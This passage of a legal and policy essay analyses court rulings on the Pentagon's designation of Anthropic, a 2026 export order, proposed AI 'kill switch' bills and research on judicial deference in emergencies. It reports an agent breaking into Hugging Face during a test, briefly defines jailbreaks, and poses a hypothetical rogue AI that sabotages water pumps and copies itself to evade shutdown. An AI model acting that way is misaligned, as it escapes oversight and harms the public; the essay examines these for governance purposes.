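This is a better argument than Michael's because it doesn't depend on sabotage. Soldiers under attack are in the same danger whether their software fails through malice or because its developer trained it in good faith to hold back. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the same point. The institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, also argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

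The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Department had notified Anthropic promptly after the exclusion and then given it a fair chance to object. It also held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored regulating AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the majority had turned a law against sabotage into a means of winning contract disputes. A contractor that wants to limit how the government uses its product must now, she wrote, "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress passed the 2018 act to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not intend it to be used against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

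Her objection is strongest when applied to other suppliers. According to Anthropic, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every software company does that to its own products, and many build in limits on what customers can do, so the definition covers almost all of them. The secretary is then limited mainly by his own findings that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder would work, which judges review with deference.

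Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and defenders of the majority can argue that the change should have some effect. It would also have an effect under Henderson's reading, because "any person" determines who can pose a risk and could include a disloyal employee at a friendly company. The phrase doesn't determine what conduct counts. On that question the two sides had little more than the word "manipulate" to work with. The majority's reading is possible, but the words next to "manipulate" in the statute favor Henderson.

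### Statutes or deference?

Neither ruling overturns the other, because each court reviewed only the designation made under the statute before it. Under the 2018 act, contractors must still keep Claude out of their work for the Department, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

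The difference between the statutes explains most of the disagreement over whether Anthropic met the definition of a risk. The D.C. Circuit majority described section 3252 as narrower than the 2018 act. If Katsas had been applying section 3252, he would have had to call Anthropic an adversary, and the government might have lost. If Lin had been applying the 2018 act, she might have accepted that "any person" included Anthropic. She would probably still have ruled for the company, because she also found retaliation, a lack of notice and a failure to consider milder measures, and none of those findings depended on the word "adversary".

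The courts also drew different conclusions from much of the same evidence.

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's refusals of government requests | A health agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem | Showed that trained restrictions can block government work |
| A question from Anthropic about a military operation | One remark with no action behind it, and Amodei said he had no objection to the use | Left the Department unsure that Claude would perform |
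| Anthropic's control over Claude | None after installation, and the Department tests new versions | Enough that Anthropic trains the model and could update it |
| Reason for the designation | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Required beforehand | Sufficient afterwards |

Some of this reflects the measures each court reviewed. Lin reviewed a ban covering agencies with no military role and a legally indefensible order against private business. A court can easily infer punishment from measures so much broader than the danger. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Department's own supply chain, which fits the stated risk more closely.

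The evidence on motive is also mixed. Two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it rejected the contract term, which supports Katsas's view. But the government later told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that accepting the term on February 27 would not have spared the company. The dispute had been in the newspapers since January, and Michael's memo gave hostility in the press as a reason for the designation. That is hard to explain if criticism played no part. The ultimatum still suggests that the Department might have designated Anthropic even if the company had refused in private, but it does much less to explain Hegseth's ban on private business.

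The rest of the split comes from how far the judges deferred to the government on facts. Katsas let the Department judge how serious the risk was, though he did not defer to it on what "manipulate" meant. Lin said that the government was owed deference on national security, but she required some "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its product. The majority asked whether the Department's worry was reasonable. The choice between these standards matters a great deal with AI, because nobody can fully inspect a large model. Lin's standard could stop a justified precaution, because specific grounds to expect sabotage will seldom exist before it happens. But the majority's standard could allow almost any exclusion, because an official can almost always describe a reasonable worry about what any company's next model might do.

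The majority's position on notice is weaker. Hegseth found the matter too urgent to hear Anthropic first, but the Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and expected the company to keep supplying the model in the meantime. The government can fairly answer that an army cannot remove software from its systems overnight during a conflict, and that stopping new uses may have been urgent. Still, the D.C. Circuit had held on August 18, in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, that the government must normally notify a company and share the unclassified evidence with it before labeling it a "Chinese military company".

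The majority excused the procedural shortfalls in Anthropic's case partly because earlier notice would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had refused to assume this about the designation she was reviewing. An official who has already made up his mind should not be able to cite that as a reason to skip the hearing. But the Department had since considered Anthropic's objections and sent its decision in June, so ordering it to do so again might have achieved little.

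On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. The petition challenges the reading of "manipulate", the lack of notice and the finding on retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). A week later, supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept because the reading of "manipulate" could cover most government software suppliers, though secretaries may use the power rarely.

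By late November the court had not ruled. In California, the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold since the spring, when both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Congress could also settle the matter. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an observer's account of a July hearing, mentions a pending defense bill that would bar the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

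### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, while both cases were pending, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government uses these letters to notify a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. This one covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and every foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented.

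Anthropic announced the same day that it had disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The shutdown applied to all customers, including Americans, although the order concerned only foreigners (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The company probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

The government did not publish the order. Anthropic described it as an export-control directive that cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The reported concern in June was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it ignores its safeguards. In March, Department of War officials had feared nearly the opposite, that Anthropic's restrictions would hold when the military wanted them gone. Both fears could be justified, since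 a model can refuse a legitimate user and still be jailbroken by an attacker. The June concern was closer to the catastrophic risks that governments fear from AI, but outsiders could not judge how serious it was.

The order lasted eighteen days. The Commerce Department first authorized release to specific trusted partners and then, on June 30, ended the controls. Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a record of government measures, takes the start and end dates from Anthropic's announcements. Legion LegalTech had sued over the order but dropped the case by July 7, so no judge decided whether the order was lawful.

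A court would have had only a short time to rule before the government withdrew the controls on June 30. Lin had granted her first injunction seventeen days after Anthropic sued, and at that pace a company that sued on June 12 would have won its order on June 29. A customer would also have faced a problem with standing. The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, so an American customer's loss came from Anthropic's decision to shut them off for everyone. The customer would have had to show that lifting the order would bring the models back. Anthropic did restore Fable 5 once the controls ended, but a judge in mid-June could only have predicted that.

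### What export-control law leaves to the courts

The letter almost certainly rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the permanent statute behind the Commerce Department's export controls. The act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets people sue federal agencies. A company therefore cannot ask a court to set aside an export order just because it is arbitrary or poorly reasoned, or because the department did not consult the public. The supply-chain act of 2018, by contrast, directs such complaints to a particular court.

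Courts can still hear some claims despite the exemption. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar exemption in an earlier export statute, in *United States v. Bozarov*, partly because courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded the statute. If the June order had come before Lin, she could have considered retaliation and due process claims. She could not have ruled that the order was arbitrary, the ground that let her examine the government's shifting explanations in detail in the designation case, so she would have needed a constitutional claim to reach that evidence.

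Whether the statute covers access to an AI model is a harder question. Sending a copy of a model abroad looks like an ordinary export of software, but when a customer in Paris types a question to a model running in Virginia, only the answer leaves the country. Commerce could argue that access gives the customer most of what makes the model dangerous, while a challenger could argue that the statute covers exports of goods, software and technology, not the sale of a service. How much weight a judge should give the department's reading is also unclear, because the Supreme Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act when it ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, and the export statute exempts the department from that act.

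Courts considered free-speech claims over software in the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption programs. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish one he had written. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment, and a Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999 because programmers use source code to express ideas. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could rule. Bernstein's argument would help a researcher who wanted to publish a model's code more than a company that sells access to a model it keeps private.

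A judge could have tested part of the government's June case more easily than the forecasts in most security disputes. An expert can demonstrate a working jailbreak in a closed courtroom, and another can try the same method on competitors' models to see whether the danger is limited to one company's. The demonstration would not show how many attackers would find the method or how much damage they could do with it, so the judge would still have to decide how far to trust the government on those points.

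## If an AI emergency had to be met within hours: powers available and review possible

The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted eighteen days and ended without a ruling, and it addressed a danger that officials feared rather than damage already under way. In a harder, hypothetical case, pumps start failing at water plants in three American states at noon on a Tuesday. Federal engineers trace the failures to commands from an AI system that an American developer runs in a rented data center, and they believe the system is acting on its own. The government orders the developer and the data-center operator to shut it down by 6 p.m. Hospitals, banks and airlines also use the system.

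The engineers may be right, but nobody will know for certain by 6 p.m. The commands may instead come from a single customer's account, which the developer could close by itself, or from intruders who forged the logs.

### Powers in force today

No US federal statute expressly lets an official order a company to switch off a dangerous AI system. The government would have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, while Britain and the European Union have broader or newer powers.

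| Power | Trigger | What officials may do | Route to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | The president thinks it necessary or appropriate for national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure | Put government orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities | Federal district court |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Declared emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | Block or prohibit dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest | Federal district court, where the judge may see classified evidence alone |
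| Communications Act, section 706 | Proclaimed war or threat of war for wire networks; any national emergency for radio | Close or take over communications facilities | Federal district court, plus a claim for compensation |
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Export of controlled technology, or its release to a foreigner | Require a license | Federal district court, mainly for constitutional claims or excess of power |
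| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security | Make regulations with the force of an act of Parliament | High Court |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | Suspected breach or systemic risk from a general-purpose model | Evaluate the model; request that its provider restrict or withdraw it | EU General Court |

The Defense Production Act is the American law that fits best, but Congress wrote it to obtain goods, and officials would be using it to shut off a product. In 2026, according to the newsletter *The Monday Briefing*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used it to make a company resume moving oil through a California pipeline. Commerce Department regulations under the act also allow directives that make a company stop or reduce production, and officials could try to stretch these to cover the supply of computing power. The developer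 would answer that the allocation power is for sharing out scarce supplies, and that no president has used it to turn a product off. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the major questions doctrine to require new legislation before agencies can restrict AI models, and the developer could just as naturally raise that objection here.

Officials would also have to check whether the Defense Production Act was in force, because most of it expires unless Congress renews it. The 2018 renewal ran only until September 30, 2025, so the power depends on later extensions. If the act is in force, a data-center operator has little reason to resist an order under it, because the act protects companies from damages claims for complying, even if a court later declares the order invalid.

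IEEPA applies only to threats that have a foreign source. An AI system acting on its own in Virginia may not have one, which would give officials a reason to look for foreign involvement. The act also bars presidents from restricting trade in informational materials. In September 2020 Judge Carl Nichols in Washington relied partly on that limit to block a ban on TikTok downloads. He heard argument on a Sunday morning and ruled that night, hours before the ban was to take effect. The developer of an AI system that produces text would make the same argument. The 2026 tariff ruling did not settle how far the act's other powers reach.

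Congress extended section 706 of the Communications Act to wire networks in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. To use that power in an emergency short of war, such as failing water pumps, the president would have to proclaim a threat of war. Even then, the section covers only communications facilities. It might let the president cut a data center's fiber links, but it probably does not cover the computers inside. An owner who rejects the compensation the president sets receives 75 percent of it and may sue for the rest.

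Export controls cover foreigners' access and would not directly stop a system from damaging American pumps, but they increasingly reach data centers. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that, under a Commerce rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, an overseas operator can need a license to start supplying significant computing power from controlled chips to a company headquartered in China. The House has also passed a bill that would let Commerce license remote access to such equipment.

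Officials could instead seek a court order before acting. In April 2011 the Justice Department sued the unknown people behind Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers that stole banking passwords. A federal judge in Connecticut issued a temporary order that let the government replace the network's control servers and send the hijacked machines a command to stop. The department relied on laws against fraud and illegal interception, which apply to wrongdoing by people. If the system damaged the pumps and nobody intended it, the government might have no violation to allege.

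### Britain and the European Union

The British power covers the scenario most clearly, because the 2004 act expressly includes disruption of water supplies. Ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The king normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations can prohibit almost any activity, but they must be proportionate and cannot amend the Human Rights Act. They lapse after thirty days at most, or after seven if Parliament has not approved them.

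Judges can quash emergency regulations made under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, as they can other secondary legislation. Ministers did not make any even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the courts have not had to decide how much to defer to ministers when reviewing them. These regulations would also do little about an AI system running on servers in Virginia, beyond cutting its British connections.

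The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 92 it can examine a model, including its source code, if documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. Under Article 93 it can request that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, but the Commission can skip this step when the matter is too urgent to wait. Neither article covers data-center operators.

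A provider has about two months to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul a Commission decision, which stays in force unless the court's president suspends it. Lawyers may dispute whether a Commission "request" counts as a decision. The fine a provider risks by ignoring one, up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, suggests that a request does count.

### Two American bills

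Two bills introduced in the House in July 2026 would replace this improvisation with a power written for AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as drafted that month, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a loss of control, meaning the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, regardless of the harm that results.

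The pump incident would probably qualify as a loss of control. But the draft covers only companies that operate the technology, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It probably doesn't cover the data-center operator, even though that company can cut the power if the developer can't or won't act.

Under the same draft, the developer has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and defying it can cost $20 million a day. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The developer can seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no expiry date for orders, no standard of review and no deadline for the court.

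A breach in July 2026 prompted the bill: an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. But the bill excludes incidents that happen in structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would cover a similar breach.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets the threshold at a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that developers would have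 to report incidents that did no harm, while the government could act only on large ones. Three broken water plants might not meet the threshold unless officials expected many more to follow.

A judge reviewing a Kill Switch order would ask what had happened, and could learn much of that from logs and damage reports. Under the FRONTIER trigger, the judge would have to assess a forecast, as the judges did with Britain's terrorism emergency, but the government could act before anyone died.

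The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary restrict a developer in two stages. The secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without warning if there is no time to give it. The developer has ten days to request a hearing within the department, where it can see the evidence the secretary relied on and the secretary must prove the case. The secretary has 30 days to decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the restriction in force, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings. A federal district court in Washington can then strike down the final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

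Until that final order, however, the courts have no power over the shutdown. Even a developer that requested a hearing on the first day could be shut down for 37 days, more than twice as long as the June order against Anthropic lasted. The 37 days consist of 30 for the decision and seven more before the order lapses. If the secretary let it lapse, no judge could ever have decided whether the risk was imminent.

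The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional. That exception covers challenges to the law in general, but it doesn't clearly cover a claim that a particular order punished a developer's speech, the kind of claim on which Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic. A judge might still hear such a claim, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court required very clear wording before it would read a statute as barring judicial review of constitutional claims.

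In return, the bill would forbid every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. A president could no longer rely on a broad reading of the Defense Production Act to do so. That limit would not have stopped the March designation of Anthropic, because the Department of War did not claim such a risk. The bill would also bind anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer break it, which could include the data-center operator.

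Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. The Kill Switch bill was in committee. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy proposed requiring a shutdown switch that only the companies would control. Rand Paul blocked a quick vote on the proposal on September 16, asking whether doctors would have to build such a switch into drug-prescription software (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would reduce the need for emergency orders by pausing advanced AI development and then requiring federal approval before release (Associated Press, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

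Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that Trump's AI executive order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass the courts. By mid-October the government had not published the order's framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A judge cannot hold officials to a framework that nobody outside the government has read. Officials may not even need to issue a shutdown order, since a developer that fears losing federal business might agree to a shutdown by telephone, which would leave its customers with no government decision to challenge.

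### From the order to the judgment

If officials issued an order under existing American law, the developer would ask a federal district judge for a temporary restraining order. The judge can grant one without hearing the government, but only on sworn evidence of immediate, irreparable harm, and government lawyers can usually be reached by telephone. A restraining order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the government's consent. Normally neither side can appeal a temporary restraining order. But in April 2025 the Supreme Court treated one as appealable because it worked like a longer injunction. The government would probably ask an appeals court for a stay within hours.

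The judge then hears more evidence and decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction. Either side can appeal that decision. In San Francisco, Anthropic obtained its injunction 17 days after suing and its judgment after 171 days. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse interim relief and 200 days to decide the case.

The table applies those speeds to the invented case. The third column assumes the engineers were wrong about the system. The fourth assumes they were right and a judge halted the shutdown anyway.

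| Time | Stage | Harm done by a wrong order | Harm done by wrongly halting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Officials serve the order | None yet | None yet; the pumps were already failing |
| Hour 6 | Deadline; a complaint may just have reached a judge | Service stops for every customer | If the judge acted before the deadline, the system is still running |
| Hours 6–48 | Temporary restraining order granted or refused | Up to two days of canceled operations and grounded flights | The system restarts, more pumps fail, and it may copy itself to other computers |
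| Day 14 | Temporary order ends or is extended | Customers have started moving to competitors | Up to two weeks of damage, and copies that no order can find |
| Weeks 3–8 | Preliminary injunction and appeal | The developer has lost contracts and perhaps investors | Damage continues until an appeals court steps in |
| Months 5–7 | Judgment | Most losses are final, since the government rarely has to pay damages | The ruling vindicates the officials but repairs nothing |

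A court can undo a shutdown, unlike a missile launch, by ordering the system back on. But patients who depended on the system may die before then, and copies of a dangerous system may survive any ruling. The Kill Switch draft addresses part of this problem by requiring the developer to preserve the model and its activity logs, which also gives a judge evidence to review.

The choice between the two harms can be put as a sum. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outage costs $40 million a day, and that a rogue system would do $400 million of damage a day. If p is the chance that the engineers are right, the shutdown is worth keeping when:

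p × $400 million > $40 million, or p > 10%

At noon the engineers may reasonably put p at 30 percent, which justifies the order. If they lower it to 5 percent by Thursday after reading the logs, the expected damage falls to $20 million a day and the system should go back on. The order and its reversal would both be right, and the main benefit of a fast hearing would be to find out sooner whether the system should go back on.

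That answer changes if a rogue system has a 1 percent chance of escaping and doing $100 billion of damage. At p = 5 percent, this adds 0.05 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $50 million to the expected cost of turning the system on, and the shutdown should stay in place. The decision then depends on the 1 percent figure, which nobody can measure. The collider problem also involved a risk like this, but here it must be weighed against the harm from an outage.

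A judge could limit a shutdown order instead of upholding or blocking all of it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown order would disrupt businesses that rely on the model. A restraining order could keep the system away from industrial controls but restore it for hospitals, or close only one account. The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary impose such partial restrictions. They work only if the developer can still enforce them on the system, which may be in doubt.

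### Designs for faster review

The simplest reform is a short expiry date. Under the Federal Power Act, emergency orders protecting the electric grid last no more than 15 days, and the president must make a new written finding before each renewal. This forces officials to re-examine the evidence while it is fresh. But a challenge to an order that expires in two weeks may become moot before any court rules. Courts therefore also need a rule that lets them decide moot cases, as Canadian courts did after the 2022 emergency.

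Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2004 that emergency powers should need growing legislative majorities to continue. The president could act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then extend the powers for two months at a time, first by a simple majority, then by 60 percent, then 70, and then 80 percent for every later extension. South Africa's constitution has a version with fewer steps, requiring a simple majority for the first extension and 60 percent for any later one. Judges would mostly check votes and dates, which they can do without technical knowledge. But the danger may not shrink as the required majority grows. If copies of a dangerous AI system were still running after eight months, 21 of 100 senators could end the power to pursue them. The rule also doesn't help on the first day, before the legislature has met.

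Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can approve emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without waiting for a court order, but must notify a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop and the government generally cannot use what it learned. A similar rule for emergency orders against AI developers would require the government to bring the case, so review would not depend on whether the developer could afford, or dared, to sue.

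The surveillance court, however, usually hears only the government, which can let serious mistakes through. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the court had approved. A developer would know about its own shutdown and could contest it, which should catch mistakes that a one-sided hearing misses. But if the decisive evidence were classified, the court would again hear only the government on that evidence.

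A panel of judges chosen in advance could deal with the need for secrecy. Federal judges may see classified material without a clearance, but their staff and outside experts need one, and vetting takes far longer than six hours. A standing panel could have cleared engineers on call to read the logs, and special advocates like Britain's. Independent engineers would be hard to find, because people who understand the most advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them, for competitors that would gain from a shutdown, or for the government. A small panel that hears the same agency in every case may also come to share the agency's outlook, and there would be no other court's decisions to compare with its own.

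The last design leaves the technical work to auditors. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed auditor, which would report at least every six months and tell the secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. A court could then check whether the audit was independent and competent and whether the secretary had followed it, without examining the model itself. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a similar principle for agencies' own use of AI, which he calls "deference to audit". Judges would defer to an agency that had tested its AI tools against set standards. They could also defer to an agency that relied on a sound audit before shutting down someone else's system.

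An audit covers past conduct, however, so a report from the spring would describe a system that had not yet touched the pumps. Even the 72-hour deadline for warning the secretary is twelve times as long as the developer had to comply. The auditor also might not be independent, because the developer would choose and pay it. Moving the auditors into a government agency would solve that problem but expose them to presidential pressure. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal, so a president who wanted a particular finding could replace the official responsible for it.

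## How researchers measure what courts do in emergencies

Legislators choosing among these designs need to know how judges behave when the government says lives are at stake. A few famous cases can't settle this, because *Milligan* and *Korematsu* point in opposite directions. Nearly all the evidence before 2005 came from such cases, according to *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005). Most commentators believed the "crisis thesis", that the US Supreme Court allows more restrictions on rights in wartime. A minority held the "Milligan thesis", that judges guard rights more closely in wartime. The paper tested both against a large number of cases.

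### Wartime decisions in the United States

Epstein and her co-authors used a database of all 3,344 rights and liberties cases the Supreme Court decided from 1941 to 2001. They recorded whether the Court ruled for the person claiming a right, and whether it heard the case during the Second World War, the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, or the first months of the war in Afghanistan. About 770 cases fell in wartime. Only 62 cases, such as disputes over the draft, war protests and deportations, arose from a war itself.

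The researchers used matching because simply comparing wartime with peacetime would mislead. The Vietnam War, for example, overlapped with the most liberal Court of the period, which ruled for rights claimants about 80 percent of the time in some years, so war might seem to help claimants when the cause was the justices' liberal views. For each wartime case, the researchers looked for a peacetime case with a similar year, national importance, lower court ruling and degree of liberalism on the Court. They attributed any remaining difference in results to the war.

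During wars, claimants in cases unrelated to the war were about ten percentage points less likely to win. Claimants won about 49 percent of cases on average after 1953, so during wars they lost roughly one in five of the cases they would otherwise have won. The drop appeared in free-speech, race discrimination and sex discrimination cases. It was consistent in all four terms of the Second World War but small during Vietnam. The Gulf War estimate rested on few cases.

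The result was different for cases that arose from a war. Epstein, Ho and colleagues compared the ones the Court heard during the war with the ones it heard afterwards, and found no detectable difference. They report this in *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, a shorter account of the same research. They suggest that in such cases justices stop weighing liberty against security and ask instead whether Congress authorized the measure. *Endo*, *Duncan* and the steel seizure case fit that description.

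The sample is too small to show that war had no effect on these cases. Suppose the 62 cases split evenly, 31 during a war and 31 after it, and claimants won about half of each group. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it would vary by chance, would be:

√(0.25 ÷ 31 + 0.25 ÷ 31) ≈ 0.127, or about 13 percentage points

A gap would have to reach roughly 25 points before researchers could confidently distinguish it from chance, so an effect as large as the one in ordinary cases could go undetected. The comparison also misses deference to the government in war-related cases if a court defers both during the war and afterwards. These cases matter most for emergency powers, and 62 rulings are too few to support the article's subtitle, *How War Affects Only Non-War Cases*.

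Matching removes only the differences that researchers record. The justices choose most of their cases, and they may choose differently in wartime. The sample covers thousands of rulings but only five wars, so researchers can mistake the effects of whatever else was happening in the 1940s for effects of war.

If the finding about ordinary cases is right, it supports Justice Jackson's fear about precedents. Epstein and colleagues advise judges to give less weight in ordinary cases to principles set in wartime, and lawyers to point out when a precedent dates from wartime.

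Other political scientists counted wins for the president instead of wins for claimants. They studied Supreme Court cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the federal government was a party, and found that justices were about 8 percentage points more likely to side with the president during major wars. The drop in Epstein's ordinary cases was about the same size, but it measures something different, since a president can win a tax case that restricts nobody's rights.

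Federal appeals courts must hear the appeals that litigants bring, so their decisions can help show whether the justices' choice of cases skews findings about the Supreme Court. *Judicial Decision Making During Wartime* (Clark 2006) drew on a hundred years of appeals court decisions. In criminal cases, it found that judges' preferences shifted during wars, but it found no evidence that judges deferred more to the executive. A century is a long time to treat as one sample, since the executive in 1920 had few of the agencies and powers it had in 2000.

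Averages may also hide differences between judges. *The Differential Effect of War on Liberal and Conservative Judges* (2022), which also covers the appeals courts, found that war mainly changes the votes of liberal judges in criminal and civil liberties cases. A study of a mostly conservative court might therefore find no wartime effect even if the court's liberal judges had changed their votes.

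### Recording who won, or how hard the court looked

All these researchers had to reduce long opinions to numbers. Recording who won is simple and repeatable, but it leaves out much of what matters about a ruling, such as how closely the judges examined the government's case. The British detention ruling of 2004 counts as a government defeat, although most of the judges let the government's forecast of attacks stand. The German "emergency brake" decisions and the English *Dolan* ruling both count as government victories, although the German judges examined the restrictions much more closely.

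Dismissals are harder to classify. *Proportionality, Evidence and the COVID-19-Jurisprudence in Germany* reports that the Federal Constitutional Court's annual report of March 2021 listed 880 proceedings related to the virus, and that the court rejected some of them on formal grounds. If, hypothetically, the court had dismissed 800 on those grounds and ruled against the government in 8 of the other 80, the government's rate of defeat would be 0.9 percent with dismissals counted as victories and 10 percent with dismissals excluded. Both methods are valid, because the lower rate measures a citizen's chance of stopping a measure by suing, while the higher one measures how strictly judges review the measures they examine.

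The alternative is to score the degree of deference. A researcher might give 0 to a court that refuses to hear the dispute, 1 to one that accepts the government's facts without evidence, 2 to one that asks for evidence and accepts any tenable view of it, and 3 to one that decides the facts for itself. *Korematsu* would score 1, and the emergency-brake decisions would score 2. But people reading the same opinion will sometimes disagree, so researchers usually have two readers score each case and calculate how far their agreement exceeds chance:

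(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers agree on 80 percent of cases and would have agreed on 50 percent by guessing, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which most researchers regard as acceptable but not strong. Agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right, however. If both readers know that the government lost, they may both read a passage as strict that they would otherwise have found deferential.

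Language models could score thousands of judgments in many languages, more than a team of law students could. Rosamond Thalken and colleagues tested models on a similar task in *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023). Legal experts labeled passages from Supreme Court opinions by their style of reasoning, and models then tried to do the same. Models given only the experts' written instructions did poorly, and a smaller model trained on the experts' labels did best. Newer models may do better with instructions alone, but researchers would still need experts' labels to check. Famous cases are also harder to score reliably. A model has probably been trained on a lot of commentary calling *Korematsu* deferential, so its score for that opinion may repeat the commentary. Rulings issued after the model's training ended would make a fairer test.

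### Counting across countries in the pandemic

Unlike wars, the pandemic exposed almost every country to the same danger at once, which let researchers compare their responses. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than one hundred countries in the first months of the pandemic to test the common belief that executives face few real checks in a crisis. For each country, they recorded the legal basis of the response, the oversight by courts and legislatures, and any resistance from regional governments.

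They concluded that all three had constrained national executives. Courts had insisted on correct procedure, weighed restrictions against rights, and sometimes ordered governments to do more. Because the survey describes countries, it can show that judges in many places intervened, but it may not clearly distinguish a country where judges overturned one rule and turned away fifty other claims from one where they overturned most of what they reviewed. The survey also came too early to include most final judgments.

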